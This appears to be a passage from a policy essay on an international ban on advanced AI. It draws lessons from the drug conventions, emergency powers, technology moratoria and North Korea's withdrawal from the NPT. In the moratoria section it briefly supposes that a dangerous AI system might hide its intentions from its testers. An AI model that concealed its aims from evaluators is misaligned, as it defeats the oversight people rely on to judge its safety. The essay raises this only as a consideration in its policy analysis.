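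Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025 and put him on a plane to the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In April 2026 its judges sent him to trial over the murders of 76 people and the attempted murders of two others (Interaksyon's *ICC confirms trial against Duterte* (2026)). Prosecutors say he created, funded and armed death squads, first as mayor of Davao City and then as president. The trial opened on 30 November 2026, and Duterte pleaded not guilty to all the charges (AFP's *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026)). His lawyers argue that there was no state-wide policy and that he is not responsible for murders that police and armed groups allegedly committed. If convicted, he could go to prison for life.

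Duterte had tried to escape the court's jurisdiction in March 2018, when his government announced that it was leaving the court's treaty, a month after the prosecutor began looking into the killings. The appeals judges ruled in April 2026 that the court still had jurisdiction, as JURIST's *ICC confirms jurisdiction in Philippines ex-president Duterte case* (2026) reports. But the court has no police of its own, and Duterte is in The Hague largely because his family fell out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

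### The American boat strikes

Since September 2025 the US military has been destroying boats that it accuses of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. A strike on 5 December 2026 brought the death toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). President Trump says the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. AP's *Death toll 211* (2026) reports that his administration has offered little evidence about the people it killed, and that the fentanyl behind many American overdoses usually arrives overland from Mexico.

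The drug treaties do not permit the US attacks on suspected drug boats. Under the 1988 convention, a navy that suspects a foreign ship of smuggling drugs must ask the country where it is registered for permission to board. The US Coast Guard has stopped smuggling boats and arrested their crews for decades. American officials have indicated that they could have intercepted the boats but chose not to, according to *United States* (2026), a joint statement by UN human rights experts. Saul, the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, concludes in *Killing “narco-terrorists” at sea* (2026) that the attacks were not justified by self-defence, the laws of war, the law of the sea or the drug conventions, and calls them serial extrajudicial killings. The administration had labelled several cartels terrorist organisations, but Chatham House's *Attacks on ‘drug boats’ are pushing the US away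 from the consensus* (2025) explains that one government's label does not make it legal to kill people at sea.

The drug conventions never authorise military force, so the boat strikes clearly fall outside them. The MIRI agreement would give a president an easier legal case for bombing a foreign data centre, because it leaves the attacker to judge whether its conditions for using force are met.

### What the treaties required and what governments chose

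The treaties contributed least to the worst abuses. None of the conventions requires death squads, and within weeks of Duterte taking office, the Board called on his government to condemn the killings. Gavilan (2026) reports in *ICC deputy prosecutor* that prosecutors say Duterte was open about wanting to "neutralize" alleged criminals. If the charges are right, the killings began in Davao years before he ran the country's drug policy, and he would probably have found victims even without a drug treaty.

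No convention requires the death penalty either, though the 1988 one allows members to adopt stricter measures than it requires. Iran was already executing drug traffickers in the 1970s, under the Shah. The UN's drugs office did supply Iran's drug police with equipment and training, partly with European money, until Denmark, Ireland and Britain stopped contributing because of the executions.

American drug enforcement law mostly came before the 1988 convention, so it would be a mistake to blame the convention for the size of the American prison population. Congress let federal agencies keep forfeited property in 1984, and passed long minimum sentences for drug offences in 1986. The convention then spread parts of the American approach to other countries.

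The treaties required governments to make possession a crime, confiscate traffickers' assets and open bank records to investigators. In a poor country such as Bolivia, treaty duties and American pressure together produced laws that parliament might not otherwise have passed. The conventions also gave governments that were already harsh a respectable reason to stay that way. Article 3 obliges states to punish people, yet in its report for 2014 the INCB rejected the description of the conventions as instruments of prohibition and punishment, citing their stated goal of health and welfare.

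It is hard to say how many people would be in prison without the treaties, since most countries would surely have had some kind of drug laws anyway. The treaties' clearest effect came later, when governments wanted to relax those laws but were bound by their promise not to.

### Very different laws under the same treaties

Since 2001, Portugal has treated the possession of up to about ten days' supply of any drug as an administrative offence, like a parking violation. The police send users to a local panel, which can refer them to treatment or fine them. The Board at first criticised the policy, but by 2015 its president was calling Portugal a model of good practice. The share of Portugal's sentenced prisoners who were convicted of drug offences fell from over 40 per cent in 2001 to about 16 per cent in 2019.

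Singapore belongs to the same conventions and hangs people for trafficking more than 15 grams of heroin. Its courts presume that anyone with more than 2 grams is a trafficker unless they prove otherwise. Countries with the same treaty duties can therefore impose penalties ranging from fines for drug users to death for couriers.

National courts have also used the clause about constitutional principles. Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down the penalties for possessing a personal dose of drugs in 1994, when the United States was pressing the country hard to be tougher. The court held that the state may not punish adults for a choice that affects only themselves. A treaty banning AI research could include the same clause, which would let national judges protect scientists' freedom of speech. Supporters of a ban would object, with some reason, that a country could use the clause to shelter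 a laboratory from the ban.

Decriminalisation can also fail politically. Oregon removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug in 2021 and restored them in 2024, after overdose deaths rose and voters grew angry about public drug use. Fentanyl reached Oregon during the same period, so the law's effects are hard to separate from the drug's. The treaties had little influence on either decision.

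### How Bolivia and the cannabis laws loosened the regime

People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves for thousands of years, mostly as a mild stimulant and to dull hunger. The leaf is also the raw material for cocaine, and the 1961 convention ordered governments to end coca chewing within 25 years. Evo Morales, a former leader of the coca growers' union, became president of Bolivia in 2006, and a new constitution in 2009 protected coca as part of the country's heritage. Bolivia asked the convention's other members to delete the ban on chewing. Eighteen governments, including the United States, objected, and the amendment failed.

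Bolivia then withdrew from the convention in 2011 and immediately applied to rejoin with a reservation, a formal statement that it would not accept the rules against traditional uses of coca on its own territory. Blocking the reservation required objections from a third of the members, or 62 countries. Only 15 objected, including the United States, Russia and Britain, and Bolivia rejoined in January 2013 with the reservation in place. Bolivia was a poor country that had failed to get the text changed, but it still won its exemption because it could leave and because most members preferred to have it back.

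Cannabis legalisation has done more damage to the regime. Voters in Colorado and Washington legalised the drug in 2012, followed by Uruguay in 2013 and Canada in 2018. By 2024, 24 American states allowed adults to use it recreationally. None of these governments followed Bolivia's procedure. Uruguay and Canada stayed in the treaty and broke it, while the US federal government kept its own ban but mostly let the states ignore it.

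In 2018 the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) told Canada that it was violating fundamental provisions of the convention, but Canada went ahead with legalizing non-medical cannabis. The Canadian delegate to the 1961 conference had said that his country had no reason to fear the enforcement article, according to IDPC-GDPO. The INCB has not recommended an embargo against Canada or any other country over cannabis. The United States could hardly punish other countries for legal markets that it tolerated at home. According to the INCB, member states increasingly disagree about whether the conventions apply to non-medical cannabis.

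So the prohibition was not permanent for at least one drug, but Colorado and Washington did not vote to legalize cannabis until 51 years after the Single Convention. In the meantime, millions of people acquired criminal records for cannabis.

### Whom an AI ban would have to police

A ban on frontier AI would begin with far fewer suspects than drug prohibition, mainly the few thousand technical staff of the leading companies. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, so inspectors can find it without searching anyone's home, whereas a cannabis grower needs only a cupboard and a lamp. Smugglers already get AI chips past American export controls, and a ban would make this trade more profitable, but customs officers and accountants could do most of the enforcement against it.

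Trained models are harder to control than chips because they are files that people can easily copy. If a laboratory secretly trained a forbidden model and someone put it on the internet, officials would want to delete every copy, and governments might make possession a crime. The drug treaties took the same step in 1988, when they moved from punishing suppliers to punishing possession. Running the largest models still takes expensive hardware, which would limit the number of suspects for a while.

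An AI ban would come to resemble drug prohibition closely if people could train dangerous AI on ordinary computers. That could eventually happen if the computing needed keeps falling. The offence would take place in private, with nobody to report it and billions of machines to check, so the police would need informants, searches and monitoring software. They would be under more pressure than drug police have ever been, and governments that feared extinction would be much less willing to let a country experiment, as Portugal did, or leave the treaty and rejoin on its own terms, as Bolivia did.

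## Emergency powers and technology moratoria: when temporary measures become permanent

Governments never called the drug treaties temporary, but supporters of an AI ban usually describe it as a pause or a halt that would last until somebody knows how to build ASI safely. Critics would worry much less about a ban that reliably ended, because a faction that captured the authority would have only a few years to exploit it. But they doubt that this one would end, and governments have a long record of keeping powers they took for a crisis.

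### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs described this pattern as a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the American federal government. In a war or a depression, people want the government to act, and it takes on new powers. When the crisis ends, it gives up many of them but stays larger than it would otherwise have been, and the next crisis starts from that higher level.

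New agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them, and courts that have approved a power once find it easier to approve it again. Higgs thought changes in belief mattered most, because people who have lived under a control for years stop finding it strange. Old laws also remain available. Franklin Roosevelt relied on a 1917 law against trading with the enemy when he closed every American bank in March 1933. Employers still withhold income tax from wages, a practice that began in 1943 to help pay for the war.

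After an emergency, governments can give up much of the power they gained. US federal spending fell from over 40 per cent of GDP at the height of the Second World War to about 11 per cent in 1948, compared with just under 10 per cent in 1940. By then the government had also dropped rationing and most price controls. So Higgs could be right even if governments return most of their emergency powers, and for an AI ban it matters a great deal which powers they would keep.

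### American emergencies

Little recounts for History.com that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including the one Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can vote to end it sooner.

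Nearly fifty US national emergencies are now in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48, though published counts differ by a few. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but Donald Trump renewed the emergency in November 2025.

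The 33 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list that were declared between November 1979 and 14 September 2001 are a fair test of the one-year limit. Presidents have revoked 22 of them, sometimes only to fold them into a newer one, and nine were still in force in June 2026. The automatic limit clearly ended just one, a freeze on certain Russian property, which the president had already replaced with a new emergency. One from April 1980 seems to have been forgotten, since nobody renewed or ended it. Another, on Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House was late with the paperwork, and the president then renewed it as usual.

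Most of these emergencies did end, but they ended when a president wanted them to. The sunset clause, a rule that ends a power on a set date unless it is renewed, had almost no effect because the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it.

Congress was supposed to be the other check, and originally both houses could end an emergency by a simple majority without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that votes of this kind were unconstitutional, so if the president vetoes a resolution to end an emergency, Congress now needs two-thirds of each house to override him (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override.

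Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions on foreigners, and Americans have lived with them for decades without losing their democracy. The danger lies more in the legal powers a declaration gives a president. Diamond counts nearly 100, which come with few restrictions. Excluding sanctions and other economic orders, Trump issued about as many emergency orders in the first year of his second term as any recent predecessor did in an entire presidency. They include a national energy emergency, which officials have used to keep coal plants open and scale back environmental reviews while the administration tried to block wind farms.

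South Korea shows how much the voting rule matters. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all the assembly's members request it. Some members climbed the fence to get in, and the assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

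### Egypt, France and the pandemic

Egypt lived under emergency law almost continuously from the 1967 war with Israel until 2012. The government lifted it in 1980, but brought it back the next year after soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat. Hosni Mubarak kept renewing it throughout his thirty years in power. Police could hold people without charge, and special courts tried them with no normal right of appeal.

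Egypt's 2014 constitution limited an emergency to three months, renewable once for another three if two-thirds of parliament agreed. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared an emergency in 2017, after bombings at two churches, and kept it going for more than four years. Each time the renewal ran out, the government waited a day or two and declared a new emergency. The MIRI agreement's 30-day limit on emergency changes has the same gap. When Sisi let the emergency end in October 2021, parliament gave him some of the same powers within days by amending the terrorism law.

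In France, a much stronger democracy, the emergency ended but parts of it became ordinary law. The government declared it in November 2015, on the night of the Paris attacks, which killed 130 people. It let police search homes without a judge's warrant and place people under house arrest. Police made more than 4,000 searches and also used the powers against environmental activists before the December 2015 climate conference. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it expired on 1 November 2017.

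A law that took effect as the emergency ended kept milder versions of its main powers. Police now needed a judge's permission for a search, and officials could confine a suspect to a town but not to a house. Parliament set these measures to expire at the end of 2020, then postponed the date, and in July 2021 made them permanent. This closely matches Higgs's ratchet, because the French got back much of what they had given up in 2015, but not all of it.

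Many of the powers governments took during Covid have lapsed. The main temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it, and ministers had dropped some of them earlier. The US national Covid emergency ended in April 2023, when Joe Biden signed a resolution passed by Congress. Hungary is the usual counterexample. In March 2020 its parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. That law lasted under three months, but the government later declared new emergencies, and from 2022 it cited the war in Ukraine.

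Lockdowns inconvenienced everyone, including the politicians who voted for them, and people could see the danger fall as deaths declined. The Egyptian and French powers mainly affected suspects, dissidents and minorities, and nobody could show that the threat of terrorism had ended. An AI ban would resemble those powers in both respects. Its most intrusive rules would apply to a fairly small number of researchers, and the public would have no daily death count by which to judge whether the danger was passing. However, a ban would also cost some of the world's richest companies money, and they would lobby to end it much harder than suspected terrorists could.

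### Do emergencies damage democracy, or do aspiring autocrats declare them?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) compared sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Erosion here means a decline in democratic features, which can fall well short of dictatorship. The increase is relative, so if a democracy normally had a 4 per cent chance of eroding in a given year, its chance under a state of emergency would be 7 per cent, and most democracies in that position would not erode.

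*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier edition of the paper, covered the same number of countries and the same years but put the increase at 59 per cent. A figure that changes this much on the same sample depends partly on how the researchers set up the comparison.

The bigger difficulty is that leaders choose when to declare emergencies. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and a war or coup attempt might damage a democracy with or without emergency powers. The 2019 edition compares emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

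Turkey's democracy was already eroding when part of the army tried to overthrow Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in July 2016. Under the state of emergency that followed, his government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree and held a referendum that greatly enlarged the president's powers. Erdoğan probably wanted most of this before the coup attempt, but he could hardly have done it so quickly under normal law. Lührmann and Rooney warned Americans about this risk in 2019 in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, though they noted that American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's.

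Natural disasters offer a cleaner test because politicians don't choose when they happen. Economists who studied island countries found that government became somewhat less democratic after severe storms. This suggests that crises themselves do some damage to democracy, although it doesn't separate the effect of the storm from that of the emergency powers. Another analysis of emergencies from 1950 to 2010 found that dictatorships with several legal parties declared significantly more of them than democracies did. It also found that emergencies were more likely to begin a slide into autocracy in countries with more powerful executives. Both motives and institutions seem to matter.

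Nearly every government took emergency measures at once during the Covid pandemic, which gave researchers an unusual chance to compare them. *Pandemic Backsliding*, a 2020 brief from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that scores the world's democracies, rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline. A later study scored 144 governments from March to December 2020 for violations such as censoring the media, sidelining parliament or setting no time limit on their measures. It found no relationship between these violations and reported Covid deaths. Some of the worst governments probably hid deaths, which weakens the result, but it gives no support to leaders who said they had to break the rules to save lives. A ban authority would hear the same claim from officials who wanted to skip a hearing or postpone an expiry date, and it should ask them for evidence.

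### Moratoria on technology

In 2023, a critic of an indefinite AI pause divided past technology moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. The first group includes the moratoria on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The critic's examples of lasting bans are those on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, human cloning, and gene edits that children would inherit.

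Temporary halts to research have been lifted, but they can also return. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to stop some recombinant DNA experiments. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, biologists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and American officials issued detailed rules in 1976. The US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function studies in October 2014 and resumed in December 2017 under a new review process. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous research of this kind.

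Nuclear testing is an imperfect example of a temporary measure becoming permanent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped all testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. The moratorium had already collapsed when the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Governments negotiated the treaty as a lasting ban, and could accept it partly because they could still test underground. France and China did not join, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980.

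The bans that lasted have mostly required people to give up little. Weapons designers could still get most of what they needed from underground tests, and few people want to clone a child. Recombinant DNA, by contrast, promised new medicines, and the scientists who had asked for the moratorium were also the keenest to end it. When a banned technique had a clear medical use, Britain made an exception. Since 2015 it has allowed doctors to use a donor's mitochondria, small structures in cells that carry their own DNA, to prevent some inherited diseases. On this evidence, a ban on ASI would face strong pressure to end, because the possible gains are enormous.

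The critic expected the pressure to fail because nobody could prove an advanced AI safe. A dangerous system might hide its intentions from the people testing it, and companies required to rule this out might be unable to do so for decades. The biologists at Asilomar could begin with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, but it is much less certain that AI researchers can find an equally safe place to start.

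The critic gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would restrict advanced AI for at least ten years longer than the market would, with no fixed end date. The critic described three ways this could happen: a government might ban it outright, regulate it so strictly that the rules amounted to a ban, or keep extending a temporary pause. Nuclear power provides examples of the last two. Americans can legally build nuclear power stations, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for three months, then decided to close all its reactors. This was partly a return to an earlier policy, because Germany had already planned to abandon nuclear power before a new government postponed the closures in 2010.

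### What an indefinite pause would need

The same critic argued that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government and plausibly a global police state. Governments have tried for years to close tax havens and failed, because any country that refuses to cooperate attracts money. The reward for breaking an AI ban could be far greater, perhaps more wealth within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Other countries might have to go to war to force those that refused to join.

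Falling costs would make enforcement harder each year. One estimate of the computing done by a human brain implies that training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a ban on chip-making raised that price tenfold, three or four halvings would cancel the increase, in about a decade at that rate. Better training methods could cut the cost even faster. People can develop these methods with small experiments and share them in ordinary papers, so to stop them governments would have to police what most people consider free speech.

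Scher and colleagues accept much of this, which is why their draft restricts research as well as chips. The two sides disagree about whether such restrictions would work without a police state. The calculation about chip prices also depends on hardware improving at its historical pace during a ban on making it, which seems unlikely if the ban covers the few factories that can produce advanced chips. The argument is much stronger for a ban lasting fifty years than for one lasting ten. The critic also conceded that a global police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 considered the evidence too weak to justify one.

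### Bostrom's warning and the replies

Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a moratorium presented as brief could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without formally making it permanent. His calculations, however, often favour a short pause once the technology is nearly ready.

Bostrom describes two ways in which a delay could repeat itself. First, people fear an immediate danger far more than a distant one, so officials who had planned a launch might choose to wait a little longer each time the date arrived. Second, the delay could continue without anyone changing their mind. If healthy, middle-aged people always make the decision, they have time to wait a few decades for safer AI, and by then other healthy, middle-aged people will be in charge. Bostrom thinks competition would normally break the cycle. He worries more about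 a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. The Executive Council in the MIRI agreement fits the second description.

The risk therefore depends on who pauses. If the leading company stops to make its system safer, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, especially if a popular movement has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. Bostrom considers an international prohibition the most likely to become permanent, because no other country would be developing AI and showing the benefits that members were forgoing. He also thinks its enforcement system might eventually lead towards global totalitarianism. But an international ban that also covered military projects could avoid some dangers of a national one, such as a government using a military exemption to build AI for a coup. Bostrom also suggests a more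 limited deal, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle.

In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that no realistic global pause would have a fixed length, and that governments would lift it when they agreed either that ASI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. Supporters hope a pause would end this way, but Bostrom worries that governments might never agree. The same reader cited the precedent of controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Another reader doubted that a world without superintelligence could stay locked in one condition forever, since even a totalitarian system would probably collapse eventually.

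In Bostrom's model, each year of safety research lowers the risk, so a three-year wait falls to two years after the first year. A third reader thought the model would postpone the launch endlessly, because running it again a year later would produce another three-year wait. That would be true if safety research had stalled. A real pause could therefore become endless if officials judged that safety work had made no progress, or if nobody could measure its progress.

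In his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He recognises that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban. But a majority rule would also make a ban hard to lift, because the ban would continue if people were undecided. Häggström does not discuss how a pause might become permanent, and he would presumably prefer a long pause to a launch that most people opposed.

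### How the AI proposals would end

The MIRI agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and leave the exact test open. They suggest that governments might first require:

- years of success in solving problems of AI alignment, which means making a system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend
- established agreement that the methods would work on ASI
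- strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

Leaders might also want answers to unemployment, the concentration of power and international instability. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would rather have an agreement that allows a long halt than discover too late that a long halt was needed.

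The longer list of conditions would be very hard to meet. No government has solved unemployment or the concentration of power without AI, so an official who wanted to keep the ban could always find an unmet condition. The alignment test is hard for a different reason, because researchers would have to show that their methods work on systems far more capable than any they are allowed to train. The monitored project could provide this evidence by building slightly stronger systems in stages, much as the biologists did after Asilomar. But the members would have to relax the limits for the project before they had met the test for relaxing them for everyone.

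The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It does not say who would decide whether these two conditions have been met. Scientists might not agree on what would count as consensus. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents therefore put the danger lower, but few engineers would call a bridge safe if more than a third of their colleagues thought it had at least a 10 per cent chance of collapsing.

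The public can also reject a technology that scientists consider safe. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, although it had passed no law to stop approvals. Scientific bodies repeatedly found that the approved crops were as safe to eat as ordinary ones, but much of the public still disliked them, and European farmers grow very few genetically modified crops today. If ASI needed both scientific and public approval, either group could keep it banned.

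Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a much shorter restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause. The wait would end automatically unless officials justified an extension, whereas the MIRI ban would continue until somebody acted to lift it. Each new generation of models would start another wait, so a company that produced three in a year would spend six to nine months waiting. Supporters of a ban would object that 90 days is far too short to solve a problem they expect to take decades.

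### Who decides that it is over

Under the MIRI agreement, either founder could veto an end to the limits. The technical staff would advise the founders, but many of those staff would lose their jobs if the limits ended. AI companies would have an interest in ending the limits. Safety researchers are not quite neutral either, since long-lasting limits would probably bring them more money and influence.

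The World Health Organization leaves a similar decision to its director-general, who takes advice from a committee of outside experts. Its recommendations in an international health emergency expire after three months unless it renews them. It ended the Covid emergency in May 2023, after just over three years, but in 2025 it was still renewing the polio emergency it had declared in 2014. Polio had not disappeared, so this may have been the right decision. The organisation cannot punish a country that ignores its advice, so an unnecessary renewal is fairly harmless. A panel that could prolong searches and research bans would need more independence and should publish its reasons.

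On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department unilaterally used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let the company restore them on 1 July. An executive order issued in June had described the government's access to new models as voluntary and said that it imposed no licensing requirement. The government kept its power to restrict models after this restriction ended. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and in October an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how the system worked.

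The law behind export controls repeatedly expired, and presidents kept the rules in force by declaring emergencies. The Brennan Center lists six such declarations between 1983 and 2001. Congress did not pass a permanent law until 2018. Without those declarations, the rules might not have lasted long enough for anyone to apply them to AI.

### What a sunset clause would cost

A sunset clause in an AI ban would work only if the people deciding whether to renew the ban were not the people who wanted to keep the power. Requiring both founders to agree to each renewal would meet that condition reasonably well, but it could end the ban while the danger remained. Suppose the ban came up for renewal every five years, and each founder independently had a 90 per cent chance of wanting to continue. Both would agree 81 per cent of the time. The ban would need five renewals to last thirty years, and would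 have about a 35 per cent chance of getting them all.

A fixed end date would also change how governments behaved before it arrived. If China and the United States each expected the other to leave in year five, both would have a reason to collect chips and train engineers in year four. The founders could also threaten to let the ban lapse unless they got concessions on trade or Taiwan. If chips and training methods had improved in the meantime, AI could advance very suddenly once the limits ended. The critic from 2023 thought this prospect would make governments afraid to end a pause.

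Negotiators could give different powers different time limits. The ceiling on training could continue indefinitely, while the authority's power to interview scientists, monitor their employment or restrict their publications would lapse every two or three years unless renewed. A failed renewal would then weaken the ban without immediately starting a race. Scher and colleagues would probably resist an expiry date for the research restrictions, but it would at least make officials explain regularly what they had achieved.

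Another possibility is to require a larger majority for later renewals than for the first. In South Africa a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency the first time, but every later extension needs 60 per cent. Applied to an AI ban with many voting members, a rule like this would stop a narrow majority from prolonging the intrusive powers out of habit. It would also let 41 per cent of members end those powers, and that minority could include governments that wanted to build ASI themselves.

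## North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty, and whether states could leave an AI ban

An expiry date would end an AI ban for all its members at once, while a withdrawal clause would let one member leave and keep the ban in place for the rest. North Korea is the only country to have used the withdrawal clause in the NPT. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and now has dozens of nuclear warheads.

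### The first notice, in 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that inspectors soon found a mismatch between the plutonium North Korea had declared and the nuclear waste they analysed, which suggested that it had made more than it admitted. The inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste. When North Korea refused, the Director General demanded a special inspection in February 1993, using a power the agency's Board had reaffirmed after the discoveries in Iraq.

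On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, citing a military exercise it considered threatening and inspectors it said were not objective (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to a report that year by WISE, an anti-nuclear group.

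For the next year North Korea let inspectors service their cameras and seals but not investigate what it had done earlier. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter calmed the crisis, and that October the United States promised to arrange new power reactors in return for a freeze on the old plants. Inspectors monitored the frozen plants for eight years and held 17 rounds of talks with North Korea, but made no progress on the main questions.

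North Korea had therefore gained a lot by threatening to leave. A small state with an honest grievance against an inspection agency would want the same bargaining power, and a withdrawal clause gives that power to honest and dishonest members alike.

### Leaving on one day's notice

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries that were part of the 1994 deal. North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. PBS (2003) quoted its assurance that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons".

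Article X of the treaty lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, it argued that it had already served all but one day of the three months in 1993, so it had to wait only one more day. The obvious objection is that the events cited in the 1993 notice were by then ten years old.

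North Korea also said that the United States was threatening it with a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, explains that no other state had to agree, because the withdrawal clause leaves the decision to the state that wants to leave. International law arguably requires that state to act in good faith, but the treaty appoints no one to judge whether it has. Kirgis also doubted that the short notice made the withdrawal invalid. The treaty presents three months' notice as a promise rather than a condition of leaving, so a state harmed by the breach might be able to claim compensation, but North Korea would still be out of the treaty.

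Japan disagreed, and in April 2003 it still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because North Korea had not followed the procedure, VOA reported. The treaty's members have never issued a joint statement on the question, but according to NTI, a group that researches nuclear threats, the general view is that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement.

Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, explain that the notice period was meant to give the Security Council time to deal with a dangerous exit, and complain that North Korea gave it only one day. But the Council had the full three months if the general view is right, and it imposed no measures. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, wrote that the deadline passed "not with a diplomatic bang but a whimper". China, which has a veto, opposed sanctions. A longer notice period would have helped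 only if the great powers had agreed on how to use it.

### The bomb and the sanctions

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, nuclear technology and luxury goods. The resolution also ordered the country to give up its nuclear weapons and to act as if the NPT still bound it. So even if a state lawfully leaves a treaty, the Council can impose the same duties on it.

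North Korea ignored the order and tested five more weapons by 2017. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the country has possibly assembled around 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) reports that South Korea's defence minister put the number at 80 to 120 in August 2026, a day after Donald Trump said it was 57.

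The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* warned that other countries might follow North Korea out of the treaty. None has in almost 24 years. Iran is the most likely to be next. On 23 November 2026, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, cited the Iranian news agency Fars in reporting that Iran's parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave. Two states have bombed Iran's nuclear sites, so Iran would have little trouble naming the "extraordinary event" that the treaty requires a withdrawing state to cite.

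Iran was still in the treaty when those attacks came, and nobody has attacked North Korea since it left. The American government had considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. The two countries differ in other ways that matter, but a nervous government could easily conclude that it is safer to leave early and arm than to stay and argue with inspectors. The director of SIPRI says some world leaders now promote nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. An AI ban that relied on air strikes would give those leaders another argument for nuclear weapons.

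### A lawful exit that ended a treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, had no end date, and let either side leave on six months' notice if its supreme interests were in jeopardy. In February 2019 the United States gave notice, saying that Russia had built a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also disliked that the treaty did not restrict China's missiles. The United States left on 2 August and tested a type of missile the treaty had banned sixteen days later.

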